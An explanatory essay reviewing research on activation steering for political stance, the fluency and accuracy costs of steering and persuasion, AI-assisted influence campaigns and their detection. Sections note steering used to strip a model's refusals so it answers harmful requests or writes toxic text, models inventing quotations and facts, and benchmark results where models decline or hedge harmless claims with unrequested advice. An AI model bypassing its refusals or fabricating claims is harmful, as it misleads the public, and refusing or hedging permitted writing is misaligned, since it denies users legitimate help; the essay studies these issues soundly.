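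Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, use the most common recipe for a steering vector, the difference of means. They run pairs of texts that differ mainly in one attribute through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and average the differences:

s = (1/N) × Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ⁺ is the ith text with the attribute, xᵢ⁻ is its counterpart without it, and a(x) is the activation at the last token of x. As the model generates text, the software adds λ × s to the residual stream at that layer, where λ is the control strength. CAA, one of the methods in Macocco's study, works in much the same way.

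For the transport levy, the pairs would be comments for and against it. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the activations averaged (3, 1) for supportive comments and (1, 2) for opposing ones. The steering vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding it once to the opposing average gives (3, 1), the supportive average. Adding it five times gives (11, −3), which is far from both groups.

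The vector includes whatever differs consistently between the two sets of texts. If the supportive comments were all cheerful and the opposing ones all angry, the vector would partly encode sentiment.

Large additions damage the text because the later layers were trained only on the activations that earlier layers normally produce. If the average activations for the two sides are two standard deviations apart, a strength of 1 moves a typical opposing activation to the supportive average. A strength of 5 moves it ten standard deviations, which puts it eight past the supportive average and outside the range that occurred in training.

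The effect can also build up as the text gets longer. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes steered activations drifting from natural ones in size or direction, causing repetition and higher perplexity. One of its safeguards shrinks each steered activation back to its original length. This corrects the size but not the direction, because after a large enough addition the activation still points almost entirely along the steering vector. Another safeguard keeps the component along the vector within a fixed range.

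### Steering towards an ideology or a party

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards liberal or conservative answers through its attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell liberal from conservative text using only that head's output. They had 1,280 texts of each kind, and the best probe was 90% accurate.

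They then steered the 256 heads with the most informative outputs, a quarter of the total. To each head's output they added α × σ × v, where v is the difference of means scaled to a length of 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v. In the main test α was 25, so each head's output moved by 25 standard deviations. This shift is less drastic than it sounds because a single head supplies only a small part of the residual stream. It also shows why steering strengths from different studies are not comparable.

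The model took the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 propositions to agree or disagree with, with the request worded in 11 different ways. In English, steering moved its position in the intended direction under every wording. Vectors made from English texts also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

Gurgurov and colleagues did not measure fluency, which is hard to judge from an answer such as "Agree". The closest they came to measuring text quality was counting refusals and irrelevant answers. These are the average counts per test at a strength of 25.

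| Language | Unsteered | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

In Turkish, steering towards liberal answers made more than half the test unusable, while steering the other way did no harm. In Romanian, the pattern was reversed. A steering strength that seems safe in one language and direction can therefore fail in another, and the measured position then depends only on the answers that are still usable.

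Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan direction in the same model, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. A probe at layer 18 of 32 separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, which means a random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. The AUC was 0.935 under cross-validation, which tests a probe on tweets it was not trained on. The party averages along this direction were 1.94 standard deviations apart.

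The plain difference of means reached an AUC of only 0.715. Tam interprets the gap as evidence that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. But the probe also uses a single direction, so the gap may instead arise because the difference of means picks up variation unrelated to party. A better classifier also does not necessarily make a better steering vector. Gurgurov and colleagues chose the difference of means partly because earlier research had found it more effective for steering than a probe's weights.

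Tam steered the model on 150 prompts about contested issues, with pushes of 15–30% of the activation's size. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive insurance for every American when pushed left, and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. Steering towards a party controls stance only indirectly, and in some examples the stance didn't match the party. The model opposed repealing Obamacare under both pushes, and when pushed left on enlarging the Supreme Court, it argued against the idea and attributed the argument to Barack Obama.

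Tam could find no source for the words the model attributed to Obama or to a Republican congressman in the Medicare example. The model had matched real people to plausible positions and invented what they said. It also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan component, so the push is not the only cause of the fabrications. The prompts were often unfinished sentences resembling headlines, which may have led the model to imitate news articles.

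This study doesn't score text quality either, and Tam describes the stance reversals through examples without counting them. The published examples are mostly readable, but some don't answer the question. Asked what the American Dream means today, the model produced what looks like a publisher's blurb when steered left and a podcast description when steered right. The two studies show that steering can shift a model's political position, but neither measures its effect on fluency.

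### What strong steering does to the text

Braun and colleagues measured that drawback when steering the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries written by 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They made each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts and tested strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 articles per setting.

Topic, sentiment and readability all responded to steering, but quality fell substantially when the steering strength went above 2 or below -2. As quality fell, the models first made up facts that suited the attribute, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and with stronger steering they repeated words associated with it. Steering sentiment caused more made-up facts than steering readability did.

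The order of these stages matters for stance because a fluency score could remain high after the content has become false. A reply that claims the levy will bring a bus every two minutes may read perfectly well, and Tam's invented quotations appeared in readable text. Such inventions are easy to spot in a summary, which can be checked against the original article, but a social media reply usually has no such source.

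Steering gave more control than prompting in small models. For the smallest Llama, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that encouraged optimism. Steering alone produced 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, the two methods were about equal. Prompting had almost no effect on quality at any size.

Combining steering with prompting gave the best balance between stance control and fluency. With an encouraging or discouraging prompt, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model needed a steering strength of only 0.5 to reach an average sentiment of about 0.5 in either direction, compared with about 1.5 without the prompt. The advantage shrank at higher strengths, where the combination could also damage the text more than steering alone.

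Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (the same study as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), found a much larger loss. GPT-4.1 rated the coherence of each response from 0 to 100, judging internal logic and fluency together. The average was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance was also lower under steering, at 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

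The study covered 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, deception and imitations of famous scientists. For each one, Bas and Novak made a vector from five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that discouraged it, each combined with 20 questions. They added the vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength rose, coherence fell steadily to near zero, while expression of the behaviour rose at first and then declined.

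The 49.3 is the average coherence over all trials. If those trials cover the whole range of steering strengths, the average includes settings that nobody would choose in practice. Coherence of 88 in half the trials and 10.6 in the other half would give the same average. The figure is good evidence that careless steering ruins text, but it doesn't measure how much coherence is lost at the best setting.

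The results also depended heavily on the kind of behaviour. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9), but far lower on public figures (51.4 to 89.1) and on character types such as pirates and vegan advocates (67.1 to 88.7). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply knowledge. Supporting the levy takes both. A vector might make a reply favourable, but the point about hourly buses has to come from the prompt or from what the model already knows.

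### Gentler and more selective steering

Varying the steering strength from token to token is one way to limit the damage. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) choose the largest addition that keeps an activation within the normal range for the target behaviour. They collect activations from prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, reduce them to their main dimensions, and set a boundary that contains 95% of them. As the model writes, a formula gives the strength that would move the current activation to the far edge of that region, or as close to the region as possible if no strength would bring it inside.

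Suppose the activations had a single dimension, with an average of 10 for the target behaviour and a standard deviation of 2. The upper boundary would be about 13.9. To reach it, steering would raise an activation of 4 by 9.9 and one of 12 by only 1.9. Steering with a fixed strength would move both by the same amount.

Vogels and colleagues tested the method, IDS, on three open-ended tasks with six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. One task was to make models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The control score is the share of off-target answers that steering corrected, and it is negative if steering did more harm than good. The figures below are averages over the six models. MERA is another method with adjustable strength.

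| Method | Control | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.29 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.57 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.66 |
| IDS | 0.55 | 4.75 |

IDS gave much more control than a fixed strength of 1, but its perplexity was 11% higher. The comparison is not entirely fair, because its push was also stronger. On two of the tasks, IDS's average push in a small Gemma model was 0.21 and 0.33, compared with 0.08 for the fixed strength, which hardly changed most models' answers there. On the refusal task, the fixed strength did almost as well as IDS (0.84 compared with 0.86) with lower perplexity. MERA may have done badly partly because the researchers set its strength using a spam detection task. They also judged the text by perplexity, which did not track judged fluency at all in Macocco's study.

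*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* presents a method that leaves many tokens unsteered. A classifier sets a boundary between activations with and without the desired trait, and the method changes only those on the wrong side. One version moves these activations to a fixed target, and the other reflects them across the boundary. If the boundary is at 0 and the desired side is positive, reflection moves −3 to 3 and −0.5 to 0.5, but leaves 1 unchanged.

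The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. At the best layers, a judge model scored honesty at about 62–77 out of 100, with coherence at 87–89, and compassion at 71–78, with coherence at 87–95. These ranges also include results from ordinary steering, which uses a fixed strength. Coherence was high partly because the researchers looked for settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with a well-behaved prompt.

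Selective steering had clearer advantages elsewhere. It worked over a wider range of layers and strengths, and usually did less harm to general abilities. In conversations of up to ten turns, fixed steering led to the most repetition, both within and across replies, and the reflecting version led to the least. This would matter to a campaign that answers the same voter several times, but a test of single replies would not detect it.

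Steering can also target fewer parts of the model. *Steering at the Source* starts from the idea that the residual stream mixes information about style, facts and much else, so a vector added there disturbs all of it. The researchers measured how much each attention head contributed to six personas, including humorous, passionate and evil ones. In each model, the same three heads stood out for every persona. All three shared a single layer, which was layer 14 in the Llama model (3.1 8B) and layer 20 in the Qwen one (2.5 7B).

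They compared steering these three heads with steering four other sets of components. For each set, they took the highest persona score reached at every level of coherence from 80 upwards and averaged these scores. The three heads had the best average in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For the humorous persona in Qwen, their average was 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering at the usual place, the residual stream at the end of the layer. The exceptions in Llama all came from strengthening the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas.

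The study gives another reason to distrust indirect measures of quality. In Qwen, scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent, and perplexity did not predict the incoherence.

It is unclear whether three heads could control stance. The researchers found that these heads mainly affect style and have little influence on factual content, but an argument for the levy needs suitable content. Gurgurov and colleagues compared 256 heads with 512 but did not test just a few. *Steering at the Source* found that the relevant heads are spread over several layers in larger models, so they may be harder to isolate.

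### Is prompting simply better?

The broadest comparison so far favours prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using up to 500 concepts. The researchers measured how strongly each method expressed a concept and its side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance, knowledge, reasoning and safety. In their main prompting method, another language model turned each concept into a short instruction, which they placed before the request. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompting did without greater side effects overall.

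They also tested non-English prompts. The concepts often still appeared, but relevance and fluency tended to fall further, which fits the unusable answers that Gurgurov and colleagues found in Turkish and Romanian.

*Steer Like the LLM* offers an explanation for prompting's advantage. It compares a model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt, and finds that the instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. In the reply "I'm voting yes. The 14 is half empty", an instruction to support the levy might matter a great deal at "yes" and very little at "14", whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard at both.

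The authors trained a steering method to imitate this pattern. It adds

α × max(0, a · w + b) × z

to each activation a, where z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and the training sets w and b so that the middle term is large only for tokens that need a push. The training data are replies that the model wrote with the instruction, and the researchers can discard those that lack the attribute or are incoherent. The best versions did better than earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on a benchmark of concepts and on personas.

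This does not necessarily contradict the larger comparison, which included the same method. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, one version of the method raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but with an average loss of 0.12 across the normalised side effects, which include errors in mathematics and changes in social bias. Worse mathematics may not matter to someone who wants a short comment about buses. Fluency and relevance matter most for that purpose, and the best steering may be closer to prompting on these measures than the overall result suggests.

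Human ratings still show some loss of quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that raters found its steered text at least as fluent as unsteered text for 67% of instructions, and at least as relevant for 59%. The unsteered text was therefore more fluent for 33% and more relevant for 41%. At least 35% of comparisons were ties, so the steered text was more relevant for at most 24%. The loss is clearer for relevance than for fluency, perhaps because the method had to bring a concept into replies on unrelated subjects. A stance on the levy would fit more naturally into an answer to a question about the levy.

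*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to stance control, steered a model towards values such as tradition or fairness to produce comments from different perspectives. A second, unsteered model then used the comments to write the final answer. On health questions, the answers covered more of the relevant values than those based on prompted personas for five of seven final models. When the task was to reflect one requested value or viewpoint on general questions, the two methods were almost equal, at 37.3% and 37.7%. The unsteered model may also have repaired any clumsy wording in the steered comments.

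#### What steering can add

Steering has a numerical strength setting, which could help a campaigner who wants mild support. She can ask for mild support in a prompt, but that doesn't give her precise control over how strong it is, and models given a user's past tweets tended to exaggerate that user's views. In Braun's experiments, average sentiment rose steadily with steering strength. If stance did too, she could adjust the strength until readers judged the support to be mild. None of these studies tested that, and a vector made only from replies for and against the levy might change how often the output takes a side instead of how strongly it argues.

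The other argument for steering is that it might overcome a model's tendency to refuse a request. Prompting was of little use with LLaMA 2 Chat, for example, which often refused to argue a side. In Braun's experiments on toxicity, prompts that encouraged toxic summaries produced almost none, and steering alone produced them only at strengths of about 2 or more, often as loops of toxic words. With both together, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote toxic text at moderate strengths without a complete breakdown in quality.

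The refusal task of Vogels and colleagues fits this pattern because the prompts already asked for the forbidden content, and steering only had to remove the refusal. For stance, the equivalent would be to request the argument in the prompt and steer slightly away from refusing or hedging. This would usually help only a little in newer models, which rarely refuse to argue a side.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* responds to critics by attributing much of steering's poor record to vectors made from unsuitable data and to badly chosen layers. The paper's honesty vector raised Llama's score on MASK, a separate honesty test, from 53.6% to 81.2% with one version of selective steering and to 75.5% with the other. This is strong evidence that steering can counteract a hostile prompt, but weaker evidence that it beats a good one, because the main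 experiments used the same model with an honest system prompt as the standard to match.

Someone who controls the prompt can start with prompting, which is simpler than steering. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, so it is possible with open-weight models but unavailable to ordinary users of commercial chatbots. For a reply about the levy, the evidence favours stating in the prompt which side to take and which facts to use, and adding a small amount of steering only if the replies hedge or argue more or less strongly than intended.

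## Whether the fluency cost limits misuse

A loss of fluency could protect the public from manipulation. If a model writes worse the harder someone pushes it towards one side, much of the partisan text that a campaign produces in bulk will be badly written. That text should convince fewer readers and be easier for officials and social media platforms to recognise.

It was reasonable to hope that a loss of fluency would limit misuse of GPT-2, because some control methods badly damaged its writing. There is much less reason to hope this for current models, because a campaign can simply ask for the side it wants. The models in *Clash of Languages* refused only about 1% of requests, and prompting had almost no effect on quality in Braun's experiments. People also struggle to tell the output from human writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook GPT-4o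 for a human 77% of the time after talking to it for five minutes.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute that operators in Russia promoted with posts written by ChatGPT. An article on the institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI found that its models had not written the website's articles and attributes the odd phrase to machine translation.

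### What makes generated text persuasive

Clumsy text probably persuades less, but none of the experiments below varied fluency while keeping the arguments the same. The closest evidence concerns consumer complaints. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an estimate that AI-written complaints were nine percentage points more likely to win compensation than human-written ones. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) attributes a gain of this kind to better coherence, politeness and readability.

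Their own experiment suggests that readable text is not enough to change attitudes. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral ones did (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations), though with about 167 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect of up to about 0.2. Texts from a small model trained on persuasive arguments shifted attitudes 0.30 standard deviations further than texts from its earlier version without that training.

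Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

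A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained. Further training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%. This training raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points. Adapting the argument to the individual added 0.43 points.

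The most effective of eight prompting strategies told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It shifted opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for a prompt that only asked the model to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions in the study. These are associations, and a prompt that produces more claims may also change the argument in other ways, but they are consistent with the facts-and-evidence prompt being the most effective.

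### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 of these claims, and professional fact-checkers found its ratings usually sound. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The share was lower when the most persuasive models followed the most persuasive prompt.

| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, facts-and-evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
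| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

The same pattern appeared between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

The researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of methods, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Conversations using that combination contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. A participant would therefore have encountered about 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

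The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not increase. Training open models on successful conversations made their claims more accurate without making them less persuasive. The false claims probably arise because a model pushed to supply many facts runs out of ones it can state reliably. If so, better knowledge or access to sources could reduce them, much as better control methods reduced the loss of fluency.

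Pushing a view seems to harm fluency less than it once did and accuracy more, although no experiment has followed both as models improved. The Levers study did not score fluency, and it varied how persuasively the models argued, not how strongly a control method pushed them to one side. Braun's steered summaries come closest to a direct comparison, and they began to include invented facts before they became repetitive. Pushing a view can also lead to exaggeration, which a fluency score would miss.

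Losses of fluency and accuracy also harm different people. A garbled reply about the transport levy embarrasses whoever posted it, while a fluent but false one leaves the resident to find the mistake. Opponents can expose a false claim, which may deter a candidate with a reputation to protect, but an anonymous account has little to lose. The loss of accuracy therefore mostly harms the public and does little to restrain the campaign.

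Models also differ in how much they invent. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models for social media posts promoting claims from media linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. They excluded claims that a fact-check had found true. Three small Mistral models made the claim more harmful in 62–67% of their responses, for example by adding invented details. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did so. It removed most or all of the harmful content in 35% of its responses but passed on the original claim in 44.5%.

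### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled people who had strong incentives to win, across 18,978 conversations. The people included elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

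| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual debater or other persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

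The AI's advantage came largely from speed and length. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI began a 294-word reply in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and made it wait as long as a person would, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Most comments are short, so a model may do no better than an expert in a comment campaign, but matching a coached champion debater would be more than enough for most campaigns.

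The effect extended to behaviour in a separate test, where the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

All these people had agreed to join a study and discuss the subject in text. The Levers study notes that it is unclear how many would choose to have a long political argument with a chatbot. For a single message, where attention is easier to get, AI's advantage over people is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one experiment in which AI-written propaganda shifted agreement by 21.2 points and real covert propaganda shifted it by 23, and another in which AI messages on policy scored 9 and human ones scored 8.

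### What many texts reveal together

Fluent writing makes a single comment hard to identify, but a campaign leaves traces across many comments. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, look for four of them:

- **Vocabulary (D)** is the distinct-word ratio, averaged over stretches of 500 words. A low value suggests that the texts follow a template.
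- **Timing (B)** is (σ − μ) / (σ + μ), where μ is the average gap between posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. It is −1 for perfectly regular posting, about 0 for random posting and close to 1 for sudden bursts.
- **Shared phrases (R)** is the overlap between a source's 100 most common three-word phrases and those of other sources.
- **Similarity of meaning (H)** is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a source's messages.

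After rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1, they calculate a coordination score:

score = (H + B + R − D) / 4

Suppose a thousand letters about the levy arrive the night before the vote, all making the point about the hourly number 14 in different words. They would share few phrases, but their similar meaning and sudden arrival would raise the score.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis applied the score to 353,223 messages about wars and diplomacy from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities. IntelSlava, a pro-Russian channel, ranked first in four of the six periods. Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, usually had the messages most similar to each other in meaning, but it ranked last among the Telegram channels in every period. It publishes in Russian, so it shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels, and the many word endings in Russian made its vocabulary look varied.

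Rybar ranks low despite independent evidence that it used AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) linked a group of ChatGPT accounts to the Rybar network and showed some of their text on Rybar's Telegram channel. The report did not estimate how much of the channel's output came from ChatGPT, so this is not a proper test of the score, but it does show that a channel can post AI-written text and still score low.

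False alarms are also likely. A channel that translates reports from the war in Ukraine scored 0.63 during a period of US diplomacy, mainly because it posted in bursts and on similar subjects, as a news service might. A Reddit community for military analysis had very uniform messages because its members use the same specialist terms. The researchers had no known synthetic campaigns to test against, so the error rate is unknown. They state that the method cannot prove a model wrote a message. Its best use is to choose sources for people to investigate.

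Better models will probably weaken the signals that depend on wording, but timing and links between accounts depend less on the writing. AI developers have stronger evidence, since they can match public posts to text that their own models produced. They can't do this when a campaign runs models on its own computers, as a large Chinese operation did with DeepSeek and Qwen, according to OpenAI.

Identifying AI text would not necessarily stop it from persuading people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that labels marking content as AI-generated have not proved effective at reducing manipulation.

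### Is distribution the real bottleneck?

The same report gives other reasons why misuse may have had limited effects: getting text in front of people often costs more than writing it, and people outside experiments also hear competing views. It found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or more effective than human efforts. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated.

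An example from OpenAI supports this view. Someone linked to Rybar used one prompt to produce seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The follower counts differed by a factor of about 700 and the views by about 2,600, so follower numbers may not explain the whole gap. But the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain much of it, because all the tweets came from the same prompt.

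Bulk production achieved even less in two campaigns that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes their short comments and cartoons about electricity prices, data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts investigators found received little or no response. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest of six impact categories.

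These reports may be too reassuring. They cover only campaigns that a developer detected, and more careful ones may have escaped detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Views and replies also measure attention rather than changes of opinion.

Fluent text can help a campaign reach an audience. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. A researcher of influence operations said the writing seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. OpenAI also found a Russia-linked operation that had little success on Facebook but placed articles on African news websites. An editor might have rejected a garbled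 article, so better writing gave these campaigns access to new readers.

AI can also take over some of the distribution. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts for paying clients and decide how the accounts should engage with others. The group reached tens of thousands of real accounts. Chatbots may also spread false claims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (November 2026) describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate in Texas. US officials also worry about AI-assisted planning, but Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (October 2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign campaigns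 were using it against the midterm elections.

Reaching an audience is also harder for some uses than for others. A social media campaign has to compete for attention, but a public consultation invites anyone to write in, and officials may count the letters. The comments against the Los Angeles air quality proposal reached the board without a social media following.

### What weaker stance control would cost

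If poor fluency no longer limits misuse, developers could instead make their models worse at taking sides. That would also affect people with legitimate uses, such as a charity writing appeals. Persuasion can also correct mistaken beliefs. In one experiment listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later. According to the report, measures against manipulation would probably also restrict beneficial uses in education and business.

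Weak stance control could harm minority views most. A model that often fails to take a requested stance would still favor some positions by default, so people who already hold those positions would lose less than people who don't. DebaTune's developers wanted reliable stance control partly to prevent this.

*InfoOps Bench* gives some idea of the risk of misuse. In it, Quelle and colleagues also asked models for posts about 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 factual criticisms of China. The table shows how often selected models stated the claim without weakening it.

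| Model | State-campaign claims | Uncontroversial facts | Criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 96% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini distinguished harmful claims from harmless ones about equally well, with gaps of 62 and 63 percentage points. Sonnet 5 relayed far fewer of the harmful claims, but it also failed to relay 28% of the harmless ones, compared with 4% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Not all of the failures on harmless claims were refusals. Another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim.

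A low rate of political writing can result from censorship as well as caution. DeepSeek V4 Flash relayed two-thirds of the claims from state campaigns but less than a fifth of the accurate criticism of China. Kimi's developer blocked 55 of 200 requests for such criticism before they reached the model.

The benchmark measures what models will write, not whether anyone believes it, and it does not specifically test minority opinions. Still, its results support judging a request by its claim and likely use rather than making models generally reluctant to take sides. Acting against fake accounts and invented facts would still let the resident with the half-empty bus ask for help arguing against the levy.
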